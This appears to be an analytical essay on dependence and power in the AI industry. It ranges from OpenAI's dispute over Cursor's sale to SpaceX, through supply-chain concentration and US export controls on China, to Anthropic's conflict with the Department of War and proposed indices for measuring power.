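Firms use open-weight models in commercial products. Cursor, a program that helps developers write code, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* relays a CNBC account of an investigation by two US House committees, which found that Chinese models were spreading because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading models. The committees thought the United States had no open model with the price and performance that the market wanted.

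Politics can remove this outside option. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. Under such a ban, a contractor would lose its government work if it used Kimi, even if it already had a copy and staff who knew how to run it. If Kimi was worth 7 to the contractor and the best permitted alternative was worth 5, the ban would raise its dependence on a provider worth 8 from 1 to 3, giving the provider more power without any action on its part.

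### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Cursor had by then used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, already made the rival Grok models because it had absorbed his AI company xAI in February. The purchase followed an April partnership in which the two companies agreed to combine Cursor's product with SpaceX's computing capacity and SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor or pay it $10 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

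On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would wind down its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave the company a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for. Until the shutoff, Cursor would keep the existing models but would not receive new ones, including OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra.

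OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* identifies the violation as *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of another company's model.

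OpenAI's reaction resembles one that researchers have studied in advertising. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* predicts that when two organizations merge, partners who dealt with both will withdraw, depending on their alternatives and on the value and history of the relationship. Data on mergers of advertising agencies showed that such partners did react. OpenAI had dealt with Cursor and with companies that now belonged to SpaceX, and it cited that history to justify its decision. Joining SpaceX gave Cursor an owner with its own models and computers but put its supply from OpenAI at risk.

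Cursor had good alternatives to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that those models served about 5 per cent of user traffic (International Business Times, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Anthropic's Claude models already handled a large share of the rest, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for them. Cursor could also use Composer and, through its new owner, Grok. Developers who wanted OpenAI's models could have bought access from OpenAI or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and connected it to Cursor. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026), this would not have replaced everything, because several of Cursor's most convenient features rely on models that Cursor supplies.

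By a rough calculation, Cursor stood to lose little at first. Suppose each request to an OpenAI model was worth 8 units and the next-best model would have given 7. With 5 per cent of traffic affected, the average loss over all requests would have been 0.05. Even if those requests had become worthless, the average loss would have been only 0.4. But the refusal to supply future models could have mattered more than the loss of the existing ones, because the 5 per cent describes traffic in August. If Astra had proved much better at programming than its rivals, developers who had never chosen an OpenAI model in Cursor might have left for a tool that offered Astra.

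OpenAI never carried out its plan. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Reuters, 2026), the agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

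OpenAI had outcome control over Cursor throughout, though apparently not much. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI also had influence over SpaceX. In August, OpenAI announced a decision without offering terms on which it would change its mind. SpaceX later accepted stronger protections, and the deadline may have helped persuade it. If so, OpenAI turned outcome control into influence without making an explicit threat.

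But OpenAI may have made concessions too. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports guesses by the news site TechCrunch about both companies' motives. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion. SpaceX might also hope to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. These guesses are unconfirmed, but if they are right, OpenAI and SpaceX had more at stake in each other's decisions than a figure for Cursor's traffic can show.

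### Dependence in competition law

Some competition laws define power by dependence. Section 20 of the German competition act applies to companies with *relative market power*. A company has this power over another firm if that firm lacks sufficient and reasonable opportunities to switch to someone else (the outside option), and if there is a clear imbalance between the company's power and the firm's countervailing power (asymmetric dependence). A company with relative market power may not unfairly obstruct firms that depend on it, or treat them differently without good reason. Until 2021 the rule protected only small and medium-sized firms, but it now covers firms of any size.

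Japan's Antimonopoly Act prohibits *abuse of a superior bargaining position*. Under the Japan Fair Trade Commission's guidelines, firm A has such a position over firm B if ending their business relationship would damage B's business so badly that B has to accept even very unfavourable demands. A need not dominate any market. The commission considers how much B depends on trade with A, A's standing in the market, and whether B could deal with someone else. The test starts with A's control over outcomes B values, but it also covers A's potential influence, because it depends on what B would have to agree to.

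The table compares these rules with others that start from a company's size or market share.

| Rule | Test | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| German competition act, section 18 | Presumes that a company with 40 per cent of a market is dominant | Market share |
| German competition act, section 20 | No reasonable alternative for the other firm, and a clear imbalance | Asymmetric dependence |
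| Japan's rule on superior bargaining positions | The other firm can't afford to refuse unfavourable demands | Dependence and potential influence |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Presumes that a platform company is a gatekeeper if it has high turnover or market value, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU | Size and domain |

A company can have relative market power even if its customers could buy from many rivals. In 1975, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a sports retailer could depend on the ski manufacturer Rossignol because shoppers expected a good sports shop to stock the brand. The maker of a coding tool might similarly argue that it depends on a famous AI model because developers refuse to use a tool without it, even if an unknown company offers an equally capable model.

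Cursor would still have struggled to meet the German test, because it had several other models to choose from and its owner's size would have made a clear imbalance hard to show. The shop has a stronger case, since it needs most of a year to rebuild its customer service and matters little to its provider. If the provider served only a few thousand firms, it would probably fall below the Digital Markets Act's thresholds, however much each firm depended on it.

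Laws based on dependence have a practical weakness, because a firm that complains must usually identify itself to the company it depends on. German lawyers call this the *Ross-und-Reiter* problem, after an expression for naming names. The shop might put up with unfair terms for years because it fears losing access to the model. An authority that waited for complaints would therefore be less likely to hear from the firms that depend most on their providers.

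## How much power does control of AI give over states?

A firm that depends on its AI provider can take the provider to court or complain to a competition authority. A state that depends on another state for chips usually has no higher authority to appeal to, so its alternatives matter even more. The economist Albert Hirschman studied dependence between states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), where he sought to explain how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain so much power over the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's.

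Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, highlights Hirschman's explanation that the influence country A gets by trading with country B depends on how much B gains from the trade, because B would lose that gain if the trade stopped. Emerson's theory shares this core idea and implies that a country can gain power over its partners by offering them good terms.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to stockpile what it needs and to move its purchases to reliable partners. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in an article published on interest.co.nz, sees the same effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and try to make their own semiconductors.

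### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In the 1970s the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two meanings of dependence. A country's *sensitivity* is how much a disruption harms it before it can change its policies, and its *vulnerability* is how much harm remains after it has adjusted. Baldwin points out that vulnerability is the older meaning in writing about world affairs. The Oxford English Dictionary has a seventeenth-century example about depending on foreign countries for hemp.

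Suppose two countries import all their AI chips. The first has no stockpile but could build a good substitute within a year. If its supplier cut it off, it would lose 6 in the first year and 1 in each later year. The second has a year's stockpile and no prospect of a substitute, so it would lose nothing in the first year and 6 in each later year. In a one-year embargo, the first country would lose 6 and the second nothing. In a ten-year embargo, the first would lose 15 and the second 54.

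Dependence in the earlier examples is close to vulnerability, because it takes into account the weaker party's best alternative. But a government facing an election in six months may care more about sensitivity, so a threat could sway it even if the country would eventually recover.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

Keohane and Nye mostly considered pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that a state can also get power from its place in a network that many countries share. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so over time most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect* after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards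 could observe everyone.

Their main example is SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s an American bank, later renamed Citibank, was developing its own system. Its rivals in Europe and the United States feared becoming dependent on it, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels. About 500 firms used SWIFT in 1977, and about 11,000 institutions used it by 2016. The banks had created a hub that governments could use. Working together, the United States and its European allies could make SWIFT hand over information and cut off whole countries.

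Farrell and Newman add that to gain power from a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through the United States, and American agencies could oblige companies to provide information about it (the panopticon effect). But Farrell and Newman found that the country had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's removal from the internet (the chokepoint effect).

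Keohane and Nye accepted that the United States looked like a hub at first sight, but expected other hubs to develop and the inequalities to shrink. Farrell and Newman think the inequalities persist, at least in the short to medium term, because leaving a hub is worthwhile only if many others leave too. They make an exception for markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity without shared infrastructure.

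A chokepoint is a form of outcome control. A panopticon is harder to classify, because watching someone doesn't harm them or change what they do. Watching becomes power when the watcher uses the information, for example to learn which threat would hurt most. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a whole by the bargaining advantage an actor can gain from its position, which is closer to influence than to outcome control.

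### The AI supply chain, layer by layer

*Artificial Intelligence*, the supply-chain study mentioned earlier, gives figures as of July 2026 for most of AI's inputs. It scores the concentration of each layer on the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, an early form of which Hirschman devised in 1945. The scores are lower bounds because the study leaves out the squared shares of small producers that its sources report only as a group. The data come from official statistics for mineral production, market researchers for chips and cloud computing, and, for models, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models.

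The table combines these results with what is known about replacement times. The times for lithography and fabrication are based on how long the existing suppliers took to develop those capabilities.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | How long a replacement might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | No new mine needed, since existing alumina refineries could recover it |
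| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 | Years for a refinery; a decade or more for a new mine, counted from discovery |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, 100% | about 10,000 | ASML needed 13 years from shipping prototypes (2006) to chips in mass production (2019) |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, 92% | none given | TSMC's Arizona plant took over four years from announcement to production |
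| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC of Taiwan, 90% | 8,100 | No good estimate |
| Accelerators, the chips that run AI models | One firm (Nvidia), 86% | none given | Rival designs exist, but the best need the same factories |
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 | New US power plants wait about five years for a grid connection |
| Models | One firm, 19% | about 1,150 | From hours to many months, depending on the customer |

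Concentration rises upstream. Models and cloud computing, the two layers that competition authorities have examined most closely, fall below the US threshold of 1,800. The layers well above that threshold are mostly abroad, where US merger review can't reach them.

Part of this gradient arises because the study counts firms at the bottom of the table and countries at the top. Counted by country, the production of leading models scores 5,539, although this figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released in the first seven months of 2026. The three largest cloud companies are all American, so the United States has at least 63 per cent of the cloud market, which gives that market an index of at least 63², or 3,969. Copper refining scores only 2,584 by country. The lower rows should therefore be less reassuring to a government worried about other governments than to a competition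 authority. Lithography and gallium are near the maximum whether counted by firm or by country.

The fabrication figure also needs care. It rests partly on a source from 2021, before the Arizona plant opened.

#### Price and supply

According to the study, a state that controls a mineral used in chips can rarely put pressure on others by charging more for it, because the mineral makes up so little of a chip's cost. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises that cost by θ per cent. Suppose gallium accounts for 0.01 per cent of the cost of a chip. If its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost about 0.09 per cent more. The threat comes from losing the supply, because a factory that couldn't get gallium at all couldn't make the chip at any price.

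Users of gallium are sensitive to a cut-off, while chip makers that need EUV lithography machines are vulnerable to one. A factory without a stockpile would feel the loss of gallium within months. In the longer run it could probably find more, because gallium is a trace by-product of refining aluminium ore. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, and one estimate puts the potential supply from existing refineries at five times current production. An embargo on new EUV machines would at first do little to a factory that already had some, as long as ASML kept servicing them, but nobody else could sell it the next generation.

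Unlike either metal, cloud services and AI models can offer a panopticon, because their providers can collect data from users. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French approval. A state that used an American model to draft its negotiating positions would have a similar worry about US access to them.

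### Export controls on China

The longest test of AI chokepoints so far began in October 2022, when the United States stopped companies from selling China the most capable AI chips without a licence. It also restricted the machines and expertise that Chinese factories needed to make their own, and claimed authority over some chips made abroad with American technology. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China.

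Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just inside the limits. The US government restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed an even slower chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, but that summer it agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

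Chinese companies found several substitutes. The chip maker SMIC produced fairly advanced chips by running wafers repeatedly through older lithography machines, and Huawei put one in a phone in August 2023. Huawei also sold its own accelerators. Other companies rented computing capacity abroad or bought smuggled chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's slowed-down chips, far fewer than many people had thought such a model needed.

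By some measures, China kept up with the United States. *Artificial Intelligence* counts 164 leading models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter. These figures don't show how good the models were or how much computing power they used, and OpenRouter's customers may be more likely than other users to choose cheap models.

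Export controls on chips still hurt China. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. China also remained far behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

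An embargo can lose its force as the target country develops substitutes. Suppose American accelerators were worth 8 to China in 2022 and the best domestic ones were worth 3. China's dependence on American chips, measured as the difference, was then 5. If the domestic chips have since improved to 6, its dependence has fallen to 2, even though American chips are still worth 8. Having an alternative also made it easier for China's government to turn down American chips. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20, an American chip that the US government had just decided to let them buy. The embargo probably encouraged the substitution by guaranteeing Chinese chip makers customers who could not buy elsewhere. But China had been trying to make its own chips for years before 2022, so nobody can say how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

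The controls are clearer evidence of outcome control than of influence. American officials mainly wanted to keep advanced computing from China's armed forces, and they could do that without changing what China's government wanted or decided. China's most visible response, which American officials can't have wanted, was to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and ban their export to the United States in 2024. Gallium prices outside China then rose sharply.

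In October 2025 China added broad licensing rules for rare earths. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the new rules and the gallium ban for about a year, and the United States put a one-year hold on a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each side had won a concession by controlling something the other needed. It is hard to say which gained more, but China's control of minerals allowed it to bargain with the United States despite the American advantage in chips.

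### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government came into conflict with Anthropic, an American AI company. In July 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had signed a two-year contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It signed similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude was the first of the leading models to run on the department's classified networks.

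Anthropic's terms for its AI model, Claude, excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. The department threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and to force it to drop its restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct production for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

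On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Department of War six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice in early March was narrower. According to Anthropic, it applied only to the use of Claude in work on the department's contracts.

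Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law, so Anthropic remained excluded from the department's contracts while the case continued.

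#### Who depended on whom?

The department was not a very important customer for Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of the company's annual revenue, which Anthropic said in February 2026 was running at about $14 billion.

The department seems to have depended on Anthropic more, at least for a few months. It gave itself six months to replace Claude, and the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces were still using the model in strikes on Iran the day after Trump's order. Although the department was sensitive to losing Claude, it was probably not very vulnerable in the longer run because it had good alternatives. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks, and xAI had already accepted the department's terms.

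The government's legal authority removed the advantage Anthropic would have had if only the dependence between customer and supplier had mattered. Any customer can stop buying, but the government could also tell other agencies to stop and discourage thousands of contractors from using Claude. Anthropic's chief financial officer told the court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026. He had an interest in a high estimate, but even a tenth of it would be more than the contract was worth.

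Emerson described how a weaker party can gain power by cutting the stronger one off from its alternatives. The government used the same tactic against Anthropic, but as the stronger party. It threatened what Anthropic got from other people, which the outcome matrix for the two parties doesn't include. Using the Defense Production Act would have gone further, because it could have removed Anthropic's option of leaving.

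This case also meets Farrell and Newman's two conditions. The government had jurisdiction over Anthropic, an American company, and had laws under which it could act. A foreign ministry with an identical contract could only have switched to another supplier. The same legal system also limited the government, since a judge could stop some of the measures within weeks.

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that companies that control AI infrastructure can influence the terms on which governments get access to it. Anthropic tried to set such terms and lost the customer. It might have succeeded if Claude had been the only suitable model. The department did not get what it wanted from Anthropic either. Judged by Dahl's formula, the department's threats had no effect on the company's answer. The threats may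 have made other companies more willing to accept the department's terms, though OpenAI said its own agreement also contained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Lobbying, standards and advice

AI companies also try to influence states without withholding anything. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk and should not automatically face the strictest rules in the planned AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported in 2023 that the draft the European Parliament approved no longer contained the wording OpenAI had objected to.

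OpenAI's paper seems to have influenced the draft, but this inference has the same flaw as Dahl's ranking of senators. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and some legislators may already have agreed with them. To measure OpenAI's effect, a researcher would need to know what the draft would have said without the paper.

Companies have also lost legislative fights. Late in 2023, after lobbying by the European AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for the most general models in the EU's AI Act. The final Act included binding rules, though lighter ones than some legislators had wanted. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though several large technology companies supported the ban. Lobbying budgets, like chip counts, measure resources, so they can't be used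 to determine how many votes the lobbying changed.

Technical standards give companies a less visible way to influence the law. The EU's AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies, where company engineers do a lot of the drafting. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, so anyone who persuades the committee that a certain test is adequate helps decide what the law requires in practice. Finding out whose proposals survived would require comparing drafts, because attendance lists show only who took part.

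Governments also ask AI models for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. The earlier experiments show that models can shift the opinions of ordinary adults. The effect on ministers could be smaller, because their advisers, parties and opponents might correct a bad answer, but influencing one minister could matter far more than influencing one ordinary adult. Investigators would struggle to trace this influence, because few officials record which parts of a decision began as a model's suggestion.

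### AI sovereignty as an outside option

Many governments have responded to these risks by seeking *AI sovereignty*. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) reviews 72 sources and finds that the term covers several aims, including legal authority over data, independence for national industry and more control for individual citizens. A policy can serve one aim and neglect the others. For example, replacing an American cloud company with a European one may strengthen European business without giving citizens more control.

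Tran's own test is whether a state can change course. He uses *retained option value* to describe whether an alternative is still technically, contractually and organizationally feasible after a government has committed to a technology. This is close to an outside option, but it emphasizes that an option on paper may not be usable. A ministry that wanted to leave its cloud provider might have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace its login and monitoring systems, rebuild its customized models and retrain its staff, even if it had full legal authority over the service throughout. Tran compares the United States, China and France using published indicators, but these largely don't measure how feasible it would be to leave.

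The usual objection to AI sovereignty is that no state controls the whole AI supply chain. Suppose a country uses a foreign model worth 8 and would get 3 without AI. If it builds its own model worth 7, its dependence on the foreign model company, measured by how much it would lose if cut off, falls from 5 to 1. But both models run on accelerators from the same foreign supplier. If that supplier refused to replace the chips when they wore out, the country would be left with 3, so its dependence on the supplier is still 5.

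A country can sometimes achieve more by working on the narrowest layer of the AI supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* compares where mineral reserves are located with where companies refine the minerals. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the graphite, and it has little more than 1 per cent of the cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the cobalt. The bottleneck is industrial capacity, which other countries could build, but they would have difficulty competing on price. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and a new refinery could close for the same reason unless a government guaranteed its sales. The country would then be paying for an alternative supply that it might never use.

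The objection also applies to the most powerful states. The United States has the leading accelerator designer and the largest cloud companies but relies on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Chinese minerals. China has the minerals and many of the most widely used open models but lacks EUV lithography. In Emerson's terms, their relation has high cohesion and perhaps only a small power advantage, because each can do the other great harm. This mutual dependence may restrain them both, as Keohane and Nye would expect, but it does little for a country that uses AI heavily and supplies none of the scarce inputs. Such a country can't answer a threat with one of its own, so it has more reason to keep several suppliers, preferably in states that are unlikely to act together.

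## Can power in the AI industry be measured by a single index?

The evidence about users, firms and states comes in units that are hard to compare. Researchers measure persuasion in points of opinion, switching in weeks or dollars, and control of minerals in shares of world production. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index that would combine such information and track how the distribution of power changes. They argue that a democracy must keep any one group from becoming dominant, and so needs to know who is gaining power. They also point out that simple indices have changed policy before. For example, the Human Development Index drew governments' attention to health and education as well as income.

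### How the proposed index would work

Kim and colleagues take their definition of power from *Modern Political Analysis* (2003), a textbook by Dahl and Stinebrickner, who call it influence. One human actor influences another when the wants or intentions of the first affect what the second does, or is disposed to do, in the direction the first would like. This covers a newspaper that drops an article to please its AI supplier, but not a model that favours one brand of dishwasher by accident, because no human wanted that effect and the model doesn't count as an actor. Kim and colleagues chose to measure the power of the people and organizations that shape AI systems, not the power of the systems themselves.

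They describe A's power over B in terms of its bases, means, scope and amount, which come from Dahl, and its costs to A and to B, which come from Harsanyi. They call the amount of power its "degree".

The index would cover at least four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society (including the general public). Each can influence the others. Universities train the researchers that AI companies hire, campaign groups take companies to court, and governments both regulate and buy AI systems.

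Four groups have 12 relations, because A's power over B is separate from B's power over A. With six entries for each relation, the index would need 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final version could split the technology sector into, say, ten companies. Together with the other three groups, that would make 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries. Many entries would need several figures, since one actor can affect another's behaviour in many ways.

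Without such a split, the index would hide a chip designer's power over the companies that buy its chips. The online shop doesn't clearly belong to any of the four groups, although it depends heavily on a company that does.

Kim and colleagues want experts to settle the details by the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer questions separately over several rounds. After each round they read a summary of everyone's answers and can revise their own. In the first round, the experts would judge whether the index is feasible. Later rounds would cover which groups to include, what to measure and where to find the data, and would continue until the answers stopped changing. Answers stay anonymous, which matters because the participants have power over one another. Someone from a small campaign group might hesitate to contradict an expert from a large AI company in person.

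Even anonymous experts would come from the groups that the index measures, so each would have a stake in how it portrayed their own group. They might also agree on an indicator that is easy to count but is a poor measure of power. Kim and colleagues give the example of counting an actor's press releases to estimate its means of influencing the political agenda, and they acknowledge that this measure would be imperfect.

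The published paper presents a framework and contains no scores. No measured values or expert panel results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Kim and colleagues follow a handbook that divides building an index into ten steps, and they have completed the first, the theoretical framework. The remaining steps include choosing data, filling gaps in it, putting the figures on a common scale and weighting them.

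The index might never give each actor a single score. Kim and colleagues call it futile to look for one number that describes an actor's power over everyone else. They plan to publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each relation and a written explanation. But they leave open whether to combine the numbers further, and they argue for an index partly because a single, easily understood measure can be influential.

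### What the definition leaves out

Kim and colleagues limit the index to *episodic power*, the exercise of power by an actor, so it leaves out control that nobody has used. The translator's provider could delete ten years of her glossaries, but it has never asked her for anything. Someone scoring this relation could list the provider's control of her account as a base, but would have nothing to enter under means or degree.

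The definition is also narrower than the one Lazar, a co-author of the index, uses in his own work. His would cover the software company that delayed a patient's operation without trying to change her behavior.

The index also does not separately measure the weaker party's outside option. Suppose a provider serves two shops on identical terms and has made no demands of either. One shop could switch to a rival in an afternoon, while the other would need most of a year. The two relations could still receive the same scores, because the provider's bases and means are the same for both and it has not changed what either shop does.

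The index could account for B's outside option through the cost to B, but Kim and colleagues define this cost as that of complying with A's demands in their text, and as that of refusing them in the caption to their diagram. If the provider demands the shop's sales records, the shop loses 0.5 if it hands them over and 3 if it refuses and loses good service. Only the second figure depends on what the shop could get elsewhere. The index would come much closer to measuring dependence if it recorded the cost of refusing both the demands A has made and those it could make.

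This omission affects Kim and colleagues' provisional conclusion that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. They cite falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models, which are all changes in bases of power. But cheap hardware and widely available models can also give customers alternatives, so the sector might gain power while many of its companies lose power over their customers.

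### Five kinds of power

*The Digital Gorilla* divides power by kind, into what it calls five modalities:

- *Economic* power is the ability to allocate or withhold resources.
- *Epistemic* power is control over data and over what people treat as fact.
- *Narrative* power is the ability to shape how people interpret those facts.
- *Authoritative* power is the ability to give orders that people accept as legitimate.
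- *Physical* power is the ability to use force or to restrict movement and access.

Economic power includes an ability to withhold, so it covers the provider's unused control over the shop. In this respect, the list is broader than the influence index. But the list doesn't include a measure of how easily the shop could find another provider, and *The Digital Gorilla* assigns no scores.

The two frameworks also divide society differently. The index treats academia as a separate group, while *The Digital Gorilla* might count a state-funded laboratory with the state and a private university with enterprises. More importantly, *The Digital Gorilla* treats some AI systems as actors. One of its examples is an automated system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. In its framework, the government had delegated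 authority to the system. Kim and colleagues would look instead for the government's influence over the public. Even though the claimants had something to lose, they might not find any influence in the mistakes, since the government presumably didn't want to flag honest claimants.

A researcher could combine the frameworks by describing the bases, means and other features of each of the five kinds of power. Adding the results together would be harder to justify. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that epistemic power spills over into the other kinds. For example, a company with exclusive data about a market can make money from it and also present it to legislators. A total of the five scores might therefore count the same data several times.

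### Baldwin's objections to a single number

Social scientists have long hoped to find a unit of power. In 1927 the political scientist George Catlin wrote that the main obstacle to a science of politics was the lack of a standard unit of value like money in economics. Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), examined later versions of this comparison and found that they confused a resource with a relation. Money is a resource, while political power corresponds to purchasing power, a relation in which a buyer gets someone to sell. Even purchasing power is limited in scope and domain, since an American quarter won't work in a French vending machine.

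Money is still unusually *fungible*: its owner can readily exchange it for other things. Baldwin argues in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that no political resource is nearly as fungible. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack can't trade this ability for the leadership of the developing world. Similarly, the provider can use its hold over the shop to charge it higher fees, but probably not to make the shop's customers vote for a particular candidate.

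A resource can become a liability. In Baldwin's example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose. Likewise, supplying an army might help an AI company deal with its own government but drive away customers abroad. An index that always counted military contracts in the company's favor would overstate its influence with those customers.

Baldwin thought this explained many failed predictions about power. A supposedly strong country that loses to a weak one may have had the wrong resources for that contest, like someone with a great bridge hand who is playing poker, though people often conclude that it lacked skill or determination. He considered the idea of a single overall international power structure, unrelated to any particular issue, virtually meaningless.

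Baldwin still thought rough rankings could be useful within a particular area, as long as people were more cautious when the area was broader and vaguer. But he regarded the lack of a common unit as a fact about politics that better statistics would not change. Kim and colleagues largely agree, so they would describe each relation separately before combining anything.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, adds practical reasons for caution about a single index. In 2014 Nigeria revised its economic statistics, and its measured national income rose by 89 per cent. A formula based on national income would have shown a sudden gain in power, although only the statistics had changed. Spending is also a poor measure of capability, because it rises with cost overruns. A company whose new data centre costs twice as much as planned has spent more on AI but has no more computing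 capacity than it planned for.

Kitchen is open to using numbers, but he recommends first working out how power operates in one domain and then deciding which data are relevant. He worries that a dashboard of weighted scores looks clear enough to replace this work. Even a concentration score needs interpretation because, as *Artificial Intelligence* notes, it matters why concentration rose.

### How weights can decide the ranking

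Suppose an index scores two companies from 0 to 1 on outcome control and on influence. Company X runs a service that its customers would struggle to replace, and scores 0.9 for control and 0.2 for influence. Company Y runs a persuasive chatbot that users could easily leave, and scores 0.4 for control and 0.8 for influence.

| Weight on outcome control | Weight on influence | X's total | Y's total | Who leads? |
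|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Y |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | X |

The companies are the same in both rows. If *w* is the weight on outcome control, their totals are equal when

0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.4*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*),

which gives *w* = 6/11, or about 0.545. Someone who thought outcome control slightly more important than influence could therefore reverse the ranking by raising its weight from 0.50 to 0.55.

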